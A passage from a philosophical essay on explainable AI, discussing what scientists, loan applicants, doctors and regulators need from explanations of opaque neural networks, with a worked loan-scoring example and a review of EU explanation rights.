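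They also doubt that a network resembles Sullivan's simpler examples. Anyone who uses factorials can state the rule in a sentence, and Schelling chose the rule for his coins. Nobody can state the rule by which a network recognises handwritten digits, and there are far too many possible images to list its output for each. Saliency maps don't solve this problem, because each one concerns a single image, and some methods produce much the same map after researchers have scrambled the network's parameters.

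Räz and Beisbart's central argument is that as long as we don't know why a network succeeds, it may be succeeding for the wrong reasons, by relying on features that have nothing to do with the causes of the phenomenon. Networks that do well on new images can also memorise a training set with randomly shuffled labels, and researchers cannot yet fully explain why such networks don't memorise ordinary training sets too.

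Sullivan could answer that reliance on the wrong features is what she means by a weak link, but then her two factors are hard to separate. In two of her cases, part of the evidence for a weak link was evidence about the network. Deep Patient seemed to rely on doctors' decisions, and the third network used grooming. Without knowing about these features, researchers would have had less reason to doubt the link.

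AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, raises a related problem. Boge and Mosig point out that plenty of good evidence supports its predictions, but that it does not explain why proteins fold as they do. They quote the science writer Philip Ball, who said that the algorithm "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it". If a strong link requires only well-tested predictions, AlphaFold 2 has one, and Sullivan is wrong to think that understanding follows. But she seems to require more, since she wants evidence that the dependencies a model uncovers also operate in the world. On that reading, AlphaFold 2 is not a counterexample. However, nobody can check whether a model's dependencies match the world's without first finding out what they are. So either a strong link is not enough for explanatory understanding, or establishing one takes some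 knowledge of the model.

Scientists who only want predictions need less access to a model's workings. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, describe the view that we are justified in believing a model's output if the model is reliable, which scientists can establish from tests, its past record and expert knowledge. They add that this view alone does not identify the cases in which a model is reliable. One group of researchers trained a network to stand in for a slow part of a climate model. It was very accurate on ordinary tests but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 kelvins warmer than in its training data, a serious fault in a tool for studying climate change. The researchers could find this fault by testing the network on warmer seas, without examining its parts.

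### What a network has learned, and how

Boge and Mosig agree with Räz and Beisbart that scientists have to know which features a network uses, but deny that scientists also have to know how the network combines them. This follows from Boge's distinction between w-opacity and h-opacity, since a scientist may find out *what* a network has learned without knowing *how* it works.

Their example comes from particle physics, where physicists had trained a network to distinguish collisions of interest from ordinary ones. In one study, they added quantities calculated from the laws of physics to the training data. The network hardly improved, which suggested that it had already learned the same information. In another study, physicists used a method called data planing, which statistically removes information about a quantity from the data, and the network's performance collapsed. The results are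 good evidence that such networks rely on these quantities, but they do not show where a network stores the information or what any unit does with it.

An economist could do something similar with the records behind the loan network. If a network trained on income alone predicts default less well than one trained on income and debt, then debt carries information about default that income does not. The economist would learn this without examining any hidden unit. But the method requires access to the training data and the means to train a second network, which a customer or outside critic may not have. It also does not show whether debt causes default.

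### From phenomenon to model to explanation

Suppose, however, that scientists did know everything about a network. They might hope to read off how the phenomenon works, as long as the network predicted it well. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that they could not. They describe the situation as a chain:

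f ← h ← g

Here f is the phenomenon, treated as a function from inputs to outcomes, such as from the state of a patient's lungs to a diagnosis. The model h approximates f, and the explanation g approximates h. Scientists check the model by comparing its predictions with what happens, and it is *reliable* if the two agree. They check the explanation by comparing it with the model, and it is *faithful* if it describes what the model computes. Neither check compares anything with the *structure* of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. So a faithful explanation of a reliable model can still give the wrong structure for the phenomenon.

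They stress that this applies to mechanistic interpretability as well as to saliency maps. An account of a network's circuits is more informative than a saliency map, but the extra information is about the network.

They work through three cases, in which the model agrees with the phenomenon more and more widely.

DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays and did well on test images from the same sources as the training images. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on laterality markers, the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to show left and right. The researchers confirmed that the markers mattered by swapping them between an image from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers had been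 useful because the images of infected and uninfected patients came from different places. At new hospitals, where this was no longer true, the networks lost about half their performance.

In this case, explaining a model led to a finding that two further tests supported, but the finding was about the networks and their data, not COVID-19. The saliency maps highlighted the markers in the same way as they highlighted cloudy patches in the lungs. A person needs some knowledge of medicine and of where the images came from to recognize that a letter on the film is not a symptom.

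In the second case, the misleading feature accompanies the disease in every hospital that researchers can test. Oh and Jin suggest that the way radiographers position patients might be such a feature, if sick patients in all these hospitals lie or stand differently from healthy ones. A network that recognises the position and one that recognises the disease would then make identical predictions on every available image. More data would not distinguish the networks unless it came from a new hospital where the position and the disease did not always occur together, which would make this the first case again. To tell the networks apart, researchers need an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. They could alter an existing image or look for a ward that positions everyone alike, but either way they must already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

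Oh and Jin use this case to show that reliability and faithfulness are not enough, but it also gives a reason to look inside a model. A faithful explanation would describe the two networks differently, even though their test results were the same. The explanation wouldn't show which feature was a sign of disease, but a radiologist who learned from it that a network was responding to the patient's position would know what to suspect, while someone with only the test results might never think of it.

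In the third case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no misleading feature. To see what could still go wrong, suppose a sociologist wants to know how an experienced loan officer thinks. The officer happens to reason in the same steps as the first bank's network. The sociologist sees only the applications and the scores, and trains a network that reproduces every score. She might end up with the first bank's network or the rival's, since the two always give the same score. A faithful explanation of her network would describe the officer's reasoning only if she had the first, but her evidence would be equally good either way. If she happens to have the first network and believes its explanation, her belief is true only by luck, and Oh and Jin conclude that she does not *know* how the officer thinks.

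This is convincing about mechanisms, but less so about counterfactuals. The sociologist would know exactly how the officer would have scored any other application, which is the kind of knowledge Woodward's interventionist account requires. Oh and Jin count counterfactual organisation as part of a phenomenon's structure, and a model that was right about every input would seem to reveal at least that part. But it would have to be right about inputs that somebody had changed on purpose. A network could predict perfectly which borrowers default and still be wrong about what would happen if someone paid off their debts.

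As one way out, Oh and Jin consider building the structure of the phenomenon into the network before training. The sociologist could allow only networks that first calculate a surplus and a penalty and then subtract one from the other. A faithful explanation of the network would then describe the officer correctly, but only because the sociologist had put that structure in. She would still not learn how the officer carries out each step, for example whether by mental arithmetic or from a printed table.

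It is not clear that many scientists reason in the way Oh and Jin criticise. Oh and Jin themselves say that nobody would publish a claim about the mechanism of a disease based only on a trained network and a saliency map. Scientists would consult the literature and do further experiments. The argument matters more as a warning that better methods of explaining models will not make those experiments unnecessary.

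### When explanations of models help science

Oh and Jin distinguish a strong use of the chain, to support how-actually claims, from a weak one, to suggest how-possibly claims. They reject the strong use but accept the weak one provided it has outside support, such as an established theory or a way to test the suggestion. Without that support, scientists can't tell a promising hypothesis from an accident of the training data.

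Two years earlier, Oh (2024) had sounded more optimistic in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. He argued that post-hoc explanations can contribute to scientific knowledge even when they only approximate the model, and he compared networks with human experts. Studies have found that what experts pay attention to often differs from what they report, so their explanations are partly reconstructed afterwards. We trust experts anyway because they have a good record, and Oh suggested that we might judge post-hoc methods the same way.

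The comparison gives more reason to trust a network's predictions than to trust explanations of them. If a doctor diagnoses well but misreports her reasons, a patient should accept the diagnosis, but a researcher who wants to know which symptoms matter should be wary of her account. Oh knew that post-hoc methods can be poor. He cited Bilodeau and colleagues, who found that many popular ones do no better than guessing, although methods designed for a particular task can be reliable.

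His defence relies more on two other ideas. *Mediated understanding* comes from a cycle in which scientists draw a hypothesis from an explanation of a model, test it, and use the result to choose and improve their methods of explanation. *Bounded factivity* means truth within limits that the scientists state openly, as when a physicist ignores friction and says so. Both ideas depend heavily on experiments. The 2024 paper is therefore closer to the 2026 one than you would expect from their titles, since in both a hypothesis about the world needs evidence from outside the model.

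Boge and Mosig argue that explanations of models can help scientists understand the world when they form part of a wider research process, but only if scientists make them testable. Experiments should let scientists decide between the proposed explanation and a rival that fits the existing data equally well.

To make this precise, they adopt a measure from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. The power of a hypothesis H to explain some new evidence E is

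(P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)) / (P(H given E) + P(H given not-E))

where P is how probable a rational person would consider H, taking past evidence into account. The value is 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

One of their cases is a network that Schuhmacher and colleagues trained to recognise images of tissue with tumours. A map showed which regions of an image the network relied on, and these seemed to be the tumours. But the network might have been responding to bright pixels instead. To test this, the researchers stained the tissue, a standard way of making tumours visible, and compared the stained regions with the map. Suppose someone would consider the tumour hypothesis 90 percent probable if the two matched and 10 percent if they didn't. The tumour hypothesis's power to explain a match is then (0.9 − 0.1)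 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If bright pixels are the only alternative, the power of that hypothesis is (0.1 − 0.9) / (0.1 + 0.9) = −0.8, so a match would strongly favour the tumour hypothesis. The results agreed with the tumour hypothesis.

Boge and Mosig admit that this test improved understanding of the network but not of cancer. A second case comes closer to doing both. Wagner and colleagues built a network that recognises tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair, and their maps showed that it used regions rich in mucus. Biologists already knew how the defect leads to such regions, so the maps were consistent with an existing explanation of the tumours but did not lead to a new one.

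Their third case is from drug research, and they chose it because the explanation concerns the molecules themselves and scientists can test it further. Feldmann and Bajorath wanted to know why some compounds act on two target molecules in the body and others on only one. They trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of compound apart for one pair of targets, then tried them on other pairs. The classifiers typically did no better than guessing, which suggested that no general structural feature makes a compound act on two targets. In a second study, Feldmann and colleagues looked for features specific to each pair of targets, using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features according to how much each contributed. A chemist can use a result like this to decide which compounds to examine next without knowing how the classifier combines the features.

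The history of scurvy shows why scientists want more than a reliable instrument. In 1797, the British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons because they prevented the disease. For more than a century afterwards the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper tubes or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes, all of which left too little vitamin C. Once chemists had identified the vitamin, they could explain nearly all the failures and make the cure cheaply. Scientists who use a network that predicts well may likewise know that it works without knowing when it will fail.

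### Doing without the inside

Scientists can sometimes get the missing explanation from a different model. Boge describes three ways to understand phenomena using machine learning. The first is to find out how a network makes its predictions and learn a new method from it. The second is to build another model that scientists can understand and that matches the network's predictions. Physicists have done this by searching for a short formula or a few physical quantities that reproduce what a network does. The third is to learn directly from the network's output, without explaining the network.

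Only the first path clearly requires knowing how the network works. On the second, scientists may study the network to find out which quantities matter, but in the end they only need to understand the simpler model. Boge cautions that physicists have tried this mainly on data they already understood well, and that it may be much harder with unfamiliar data. In a small example with less familiar material, researchers compared AlphaFold 2's confidence in each part of a protein's shape with simulations of how proteins move, and found that low confidence could indicate a flexible part. They needed the simulations to interpret the confidence scores, but they didn't need to know how AlphaFold 2's layers worked.

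Full access to a model's functional structure is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the world with it. The particle physicists didn't need such access to learn which quantities their networks used, and the sociologist could have it and still be wrong about the loan officer. Scientists who want to explain a phenomenon, not just predict it, do usually need to know which features the model relies on, and Sullivan herself asks for at least a rough idea of them. Scientists can often find this out by changing the inputs or the training data. Looking inside the model becomes more important when a misleading feature accompanies the real one in all the data they can collect, as with the patients' positions, because ordinary testing will then never reveal it.

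## What does an ordinary user need from an explanation, and does more detail help?

The refused loan applicant wants to know why the bank turned them down, whether its reasons were acceptable and what would get them a loan. Applicants aren't studying borrowers or neural networks, and hardly any would ask about hidden units. But people don't always know what would help them, so a closer look at the model might still serve them better.

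### Six roles around one loan system

People who deal with the same system need to know different things about it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sorts these needs by a person's role. He uses a list that Tomsett and colleagues drew up in 2018 and illustrated with a system for assessing loan risks:

- *Operators* enter the inputs and receive the outputs, as bank tellers do.
- *Executors* make decisions based on the outputs, as back-office staff do.
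- *Decision-subjects* are the people the decisions are about, here the applicants.
- *Data-subjects* are the people whose records trained the system, here past borrowers.
- *Creators* build and maintain the system.
- *Examiners* check that it is safe and lawful, as regulators do.

Zednik then asks which questions people in each role need answered. He adapts an account of explanation in cognitive science by David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can describe anything that processes information. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the hardware this happens. For the refused application, the answers might look like this:

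| Question | Level | Possible answer | Who mostly asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Computational | The system turns the inputs 4 and 3 into −1 | Operators |
| Why? | Computational | Past borrowers with similar incomes and debts often failed to repay | Executors, examiners, decision-subjects, data-subjects |
| How? | Algorithmic | One unit measures the surplus, another measures the excess debt, and the output subtracts twice the second value from the first | Creators |
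| Where? | Implementational | On a particular computer | Creators |

Zednik uses "why" in a special sense, to ask what the system's behaviour corresponds to in the world. He illustrates it with a well-known story, probably untrue, about a network that learned to tell friendly from enemy tanks in photographs. The network sorted the photographs correctly, but by the weather, because the friendly tanks all appeared in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know about the clouds, but not which units in the network detected them. Zednik concludes that, for several of the six groups, making a system transparent means "looking out" at its surroundings rather than looking inside it.

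Explaining how a network reaches its answer requires looking inside it. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) studied networks that work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. A network might finish each bracket before using the result, so it should be storing −1 just after it has read the 3. Or it might drop the brackets, change the signs where necessary and keep a running total, which at that point would be 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The researchers trained a second network to read the stored value from the first one's hidden units, and the results fitted the running total better. Both methods give the right answer, −1, so someone who only wants the answer has no reason to care which one the network uses.

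On this scheme, only a model's creators regularly need to know its functional structure, because they have to change the model. Others may occasionally ask "where" questions, for example because a country's laws apply to data stored there.

But the scheme doesn't cleanly separate scientists from everyone else, because an economist who uses the loan network to study default is asking Zednik's why question, and so is the applicant. The scheme also describes what each person has to understand, but covers in less detail what someone else must examine for them. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one method Zednik recommends for why questions, produces a kind of saliency map by working backwards through the network, using its connection weights and the activity of its units. The officer can read the map without knowing any of these numbers, but whoever produces it needs access to all of them.

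### Whether the reasons were acceptable

An applicant may know exactly which factors counted in a decision and still want to know whether they *should* have counted. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objects that Zednik's framework does not address this question. The framework matches methods of explanation to what people want to know, but omits the social and ethical values by which they judge an explanation. It also omits people whose work is to question those values, such as ethicists, social scientists and policymakers.

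Kasirzadeh gives the example of Nora, a competent candidate whom a company rejects on an algorithm's recommendation. Most XAI methods would explain the rejection by citing Nora's features, such as her short time in earlier jobs. Kasirzadeh adds explanations that cite decisions about the system's design, such as which features should represent a candidate, which past employees to include in the training data and what the algorithm should optimise. If the company chose to look for people who were unlikely to quit, that choice is part of why Nora was rejected.

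Researchers studied systems that allocated scarce healthcare resources to the patients expected to benefit most. The systems measured benefit by predicting the cost of each patient's care, which disadvantaged Black patients. A patient given an explanation based on their own features might never discover this, because the problem was the use of cost to measure benefit.

Kasirzadeh's argument is less convincing when she discusses gender. Suppose the algorithm used gender, and someone tells Nora that the company rejected her because she is a woman. Kasirzadeh says this is not a good explanation, even if it is true and Nora understands it, because gender should not have been an input. It seems clearer to call it a good explanation of a bad decision, since Nora learns what happened and has grounds for a complaint.

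Her wider point holds, so users may need to know more than Zednik suggests. But the extra knowledge is about choices that people made before or during training, not about what the network's parts learned to do. The company could answer many of Nora's questions from its own records. Similarly, an applicant assessed by the loan network may ask why never missing a payment didn't help, and the answer is that the bank chose to use only income and debt.

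### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2018) complains in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers in this field mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He thinks this could lead to failure, because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps someone who doesn't. He surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy on how people explain things to each other, and highlights four findings.

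People usually want to know why one thing happened *instead of another*. Miller calls the alternative the foil. Suppose our applicant has a neighbour who also earns 40,000 euros but owes only 10,000, and who got a loan with a score of 3. If the applicant asks why the bank approved the neighbour's application and not theirs, the answer is the debt. They may also have a colleague who owes 30,000 euros, as they do, but earns 80,000, which gives a score of 5 − 2 = 3. If they ask the same question about the colleague, the answer is the income. The two questions need different explanations, even though the network and the refusal are the same.

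People also rarely expect to hear every cause of an event, and they pick one or two from what may be an endless list. Miller says this selection is biased, so an explanation that satisfies someone may have left out what mattered most.

Probabilities seem to help less than causes. If the clerk only says how often the bank refuses people with this much debt, the applicant will probably still want to know why it refuses them. Miller reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless they also hear what causes the pattern.

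Finally, people explain things in conversation, and they adjust what they say to what they think the other person already believes. An applicant who knows they owe 30,000 euros may need to hear that the bank penalises debts above 20,000. Another applicant, whose debt the clerk has mistyped, would benefit most from hearing the figure on the form. A standard letter listing the three most important factors could easily give neither applicant the information they need.

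Miller deliberately concentrates on explanations of why a particular event happened, and contrasts them with explanations of general relationships, which he associates with science. The two kinds differ in what they explain, so his findings do not show that everyday explanations are shallower than scientific ones. An engineer who wants to know why a network crashed this morning is also explaining a particular event, and may have to look deep inside the network to do it.

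### The smallest change that gets the loan

Counterfactual explanations fit Miller's finding about contrast especially well. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose giving people subject to an automated decision a statement such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." A counterfactual explanation gives the actual values of certain inputs and other values that would have led to a different output, with everything else unchanged. Ideally, it changes the inputs as little as possible.

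For the refused applicant, the inputs are x = 4 and y = 3, the score is −1, and the bank requires 2. Suppose first that only the debt changes. With an income of 4 and a debt between 2 and 4, the score is

(4 − y) − 2(y − 2) = 8 − 3y

This reaches 2 only when y has fallen to 2. The applicant would therefore have got the loan with a debt of 20,000 euros instead of 30,000. Now suppose that only the income changes. With a debt of 3 and an income above 3, the score is

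(x − 3) − 2(3 − 2) = x − 5

This reaches 2 when x is 7, so the applicant would also have got the loan with an income of 70,000 euros instead of 40,000.

Neither statement mentions a hidden unit, and neither could depend on the functional structure. The rival bank's network has different parts but gives each applicant the same score as the first bank's network, so both networks have the same counterfactual explanations.

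Which change is smallest depends on how we measure it. If we add the changes in income and debt, the smallest is to owe 10,000 euros less. If we use straight-line distance on a graph of income against debt, the nearest approval is at an income of 43,000 euros and a debt of 21,000. The score there is 2.2 − 0.2 = 2, and the distance is √(3² + 9²), or about 9.5 thousand euros. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open. They add that the smallest change may not be the most useful, since a person can change some things about their situation and not others, and that giving several different counterfactuals is often better.

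They want explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it and tell them what to change if they want a different result. They argue that none of this requires explaining the system's internal logic. They also think it would be extremely hard to convey the state of a network with millions of variables to a layperson in a way that helps the person reason about it.

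Wachter and colleagues support the proposal with an idea from the theory of knowledge. Suppose someone trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. If he thought she had a different star sign, he wouldn't trust her. This explains why he trusts her, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual about the loan network explains the network's decision without implying that debt causes default.

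The third aim seems the easiest to meet, at least while the bank keeps the same model. Contesting a decision may require more information. The counterfactual about debt helps an applicant whose recorded debt is wrong, but the applicant can't learn from it that the bank doubles the penalty above a threshold, a rule they might also want to challenge.

A bank could also give a true counterfactual that hides a reason for its decision. Suppose a third bank uses the same formula but takes 1 off the score of anyone born abroad. An applicant from abroad who earns 40,000 euros and owes 20,000 gets 2 − 1 = 1 and is turned down. The bank can truthfully say that it would have approved the loan with a debt of 10,000 euros, since 3 − 1 = 2. It could just as truthfully say that it would have approved the same application from someone born in the country. Kasirzadeh similarly objects that explanations comparing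 an applicant with somebody else could let companies hide the main reasons for a decision. Giving several counterfactuals reduces this risk only if someone other than the bank helps choose them. A regulator could expose the third bank by rerunning the application with a different birthplace, which again takes no knowledge of the network's parts.

Producing a counterfactual requires more access to the model than receiving one, though perhaps not much more. The clerk can confirm that a debt of 20,000 euros would have changed the decision by rerunning the model, but may need the formula to rule out every smaller change.

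### What European law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled that it does, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

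The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told the customer little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. Another court then had to enforce the ruling and asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert's list included the formula and the value the customer had received for each factor. It also included scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check the information.

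The Court of Justice took a different approach, ruling that the customer had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. Under this judgment, a bank that gave an applicant its network's parameters would not have explained its decision, despite disclosing a great deal of detail. The national court could, however, find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations.

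But the words "actually applied" do require a company to know enough about its system to say truthfully which data it used and how they affected the result. According to the Austrian court, the information the firm gave the customer suggested that she was creditworthy, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that, if so, she was entitled to an explanation of the difference. It also said that a system's complexity does not free a company from its duty to explain. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that customers must be able to understand which data the company used and how. For the loan network, it could be enough to say that debt above 20,000 euros counts more heavily.

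If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it has to show that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. An official may therefore examine more of the system than the customer may.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, contains a further right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but the text does not require it to explain the system's internal parts. The leasing industry body Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the article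 covers cases like our applicant's.

It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a 2026 amending law kept this date and postponed only some obligations and categories of system. The high-risk systems in question are among those postponed, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives their new date as 2 December 2027. Article 86 falls under the general date but concerns only high-risk systems, so a refused applicant may be able to use it already or may have to wait until December 2027.

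### Does seeing more of the model help?

Lawyers and philosophers can say what an explanation should contain, but experiments are needed to find out whether it helps anyone. This is difficult to test, partly because people are poor judges of their own understanding. In the first of twelve studies in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002), 16 Yale graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because they discovered that they couldn't explain the devices nearly as well as they had thought.

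Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films or the steps in a recipe. It was stronger for devices with many visible parts, perhaps because people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work. If the same is true of machine-learning models, showing users more of a model could make them feel they understand it without improving their understanding much. Because of this illusion, a survey in which users say an explanation was clear is also weak evidence that it worked.

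In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested more directly what people can do with a model, in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the model's inputs and predictions. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

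People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But the researchers did not find that people followed a model's predictions more closely when they could see how it worked. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as when the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The researchers think participants who saw the weights probably had too much information to deal with and so paid less attention to what was odd about the apartment.

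The result is especially relevant here because anyone who sees the inputs and weights of a weighted sum can see exactly how it calculates a price. The participants therefore had, in effect, complete access to the model's functional structure. This access helped them predict the model's prices but not catch its errors. A network with thousands of units would presumably overwhelm them much sooner.

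The experiments show that one can't assume more detail is better for the user, even when the detail is correct and the model is simple. They don't show that access to the weights is useless to everybody. The participants were working on a short task with little at stake, and an estate agent who had used the same model for a year might make better use of the weights. The experiments also don't show that all explanations distract people. A warning that the apartment had an unusual number of bathrooms might have helped, and it is also information about the case.

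### Doctors and patients

A person who works with a system, such as a doctor who consults a diagnostic system, needs different information from a person who is subject to its decisions, such as the patient. Yishan Zhou and David Danks make this distinction in a paper summarised in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020). They hold that people affected by a system mainly need to know how changing the inputs would change the output, while those who use it in their jobs need to know what it can and cannot do. They think only engineers need to know about its internal processes.

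For doctors, the accuracy of an AI system may matter more than any explanation of it. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, imagine a doctor in a busy intensive care unit who receives a recommendation from such a system. They argue that it is usually enough for her to know that the system is accurate, and more accurate than any other tool she has. Doctors already assign a patient to a group and choose the treatment that did best for that group in trials, often without knowing why it works. They prescribed aspirin for a long time without knowing exactly how it acts.

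Pierce and colleagues call accuracy a part of explainability. It may be better to call accuracy a reason to rely on a recommendation, since it doesn't explain why the system made it. But this doesn't weaken their argument, because a patient who needs urgent treatment may need a reliable recommendation more than an explanation.

An accuracy figure for all patients can hide serious mistakes about some of them. Suppose a system is right about 95 of 100 patients. It could be right about all 90 who have a common form of a disease but only five of the ten who have a rare form. If doctors know which patients have the rare form, they can measure accuracy for that group separately, without looking inside the system. If nobody has noticed that these patients form a group, an explanation of the odd results may reveal it. Accuracy can also drop when a system moves to another hospital, as it did for some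 networks that looked for COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

Doctors also need to know what the output means, which Pierce and colleagues call *semantic transparency*. Their example is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that may be mild or fatal. A review of systems that predict it found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the systems were described as following the same widely accepted definition, but many left out its criterion for urine output, which is the best guide to how the patient will fare. Even systems that included the criterion could define "patient weight" differently, as the measured weight, an estimate or an ideal weight for someone of that age and sex. A doctor told that a patient is likely to develop acute kidney injury needs to know which definition the system was trained on before she can decide what to do. Even if she knew every parameter in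 the network, she would still need this information, which its makers could give her in a paragraph.

According to Pierce and colleagues, scientific explanation matters mainly for *future* patients. People with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often develop acute kidney injury, and those who do are more likely to die. But sepsis can also kill in other ways, so it is unclear how many more patients would survive if a drug completely prevented the kidney injury. Researchers could have a system that predicts these deaths very accurately and still not know this. To find out, they need to know how much of the risk comes from the kidney injury. With that knowledge, they could develop better treatments and more accurate systems.

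The scientific explanation that Pierce and colleagues have in mind is an explanation of the *disease*, so it doesn't show that scientists need more detail about the model than users do. If researchers found out what causes deaths from sepsis, later patients would have what they need, whether or not the researchers also knew what any unit in the prediction system does.

Even when doctors can explain a disease, they still need to measure the results of treatment. Doctors used to give patients dopamine to prevent acute kidney injury because it makes the kidneys produce more urine. The reasoning was plausible, but trials linked the drug to more kidney injury and more deaths, and doctors stopped using it for this purpose.

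## Can an explanation that leaves out a model's workings still be correct?

An explanation can omit a model's hidden units and still be true. If a bank clerk tells a refused applicant that the bank would have approved the loan at a debt of 20,000 euros, this is true as long as the model would have approved it, however its hidden units produce that result. But many explanations also describe how heavily a model weighs each input, or what it was responding to, and they can be wrong about this. Some philosophers think that even these explanations can be correct without anyone looking inside the model, because we explain human decisions without looking inside people.

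### People who don't know their own brains

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank that turns Lucie down for a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the numbers pass through it. She points to a neuron in the middle and asks what its output of 13,483 has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank replies that the number doesn't mean anything by itself.

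Cappelen and Dever think the bank owes Lucie a reason, and that a reason must have content, meaning it must be about something, such as her late credit card payments. In their view, a system's states get their content from outside the system, for example from its training history and its causal connections with the world, so nobody will find the content by studying the network's calculations. They end the book by arguing that people have always explained and justified their decisions without knowing how their brains compute anything, so explanation doesn't require such knowledge. They find it very tempting to conclude that the knowledge is also *irrelevant*, and that trying to explain AI by investigating a network's computational structure is a mistake.

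The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from it. The British navy's lemons worked against scurvy because of vitamin C, even though nobody knew that at the time.

The comparison with people has another weakness. The stranger a system is, the less we can safely add to a short explanation of what it did. If a human loan officer says she refused an application because the debt was too high, we assume she would not refuse somebody with an income of 400,000 euros and no debt, because people who worry about debt don't behave like that. The version of the loan network with a third hidden unit, described earlier, does refuse such a person. It also gives our applicant the same score as the original network, so the officer's explanation would seem to fit it equally well. Cappelen and Dever themselves stress how much AI systems differ from people in their physical make-up, abilities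 and history, and suggest that these systems are stranger than most aliens in science fiction.

People's explanations of their own decisions aren't always correct either. As Oh noted in his defence of post-hoc explanations, what experts pay attention to often differs from what they report. The human case shows that people can manage with explanations that ignore the brain, but not that those explanations are true.

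Cappelen and Dever also discuss a device that flashes a light when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. Its training shows only that it responds to some complicated property that most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. A few bits of tape on a sign, or changes to a photograph too slight for anyone to see, can make the device get it wrong, so it probably isn't responding just to the presence of a stop sign. For Cappelen and Dever, the light may still *mean* "stop sign", because meaning depends on external factors. But then "the light flashed because there was a stop sign" could be right about what the signal means and misleading about what set it off. Researchers found this kind of weakness by altering photographs, though, which doesn't require understanding a network's parts.

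### Treating the model as an agent

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, gives a more detailed defence of explanations that leave out the workings, but only when they are meant to help people judge whether a decision was justified. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. To predict a chess computer's moves, for example, it helps to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and then to look for the best moves. Calculating the flow of electrons through its circuits might give a more accurate prediction, but would take far too long.

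Zerilli claims that we can often attribute to a network something that functions like a belief, such as "snow in the picture indicates a wolf". He doesn't mean that networks literally believe things. He thinks an explanation of this kind is usually good enough if it is brief and lets us predict what the system will do with other inputs. These predictions should be much better than chance and no worse than those we can make from people's explanations of their own decisions, but he doesn't expect them to be perfect.

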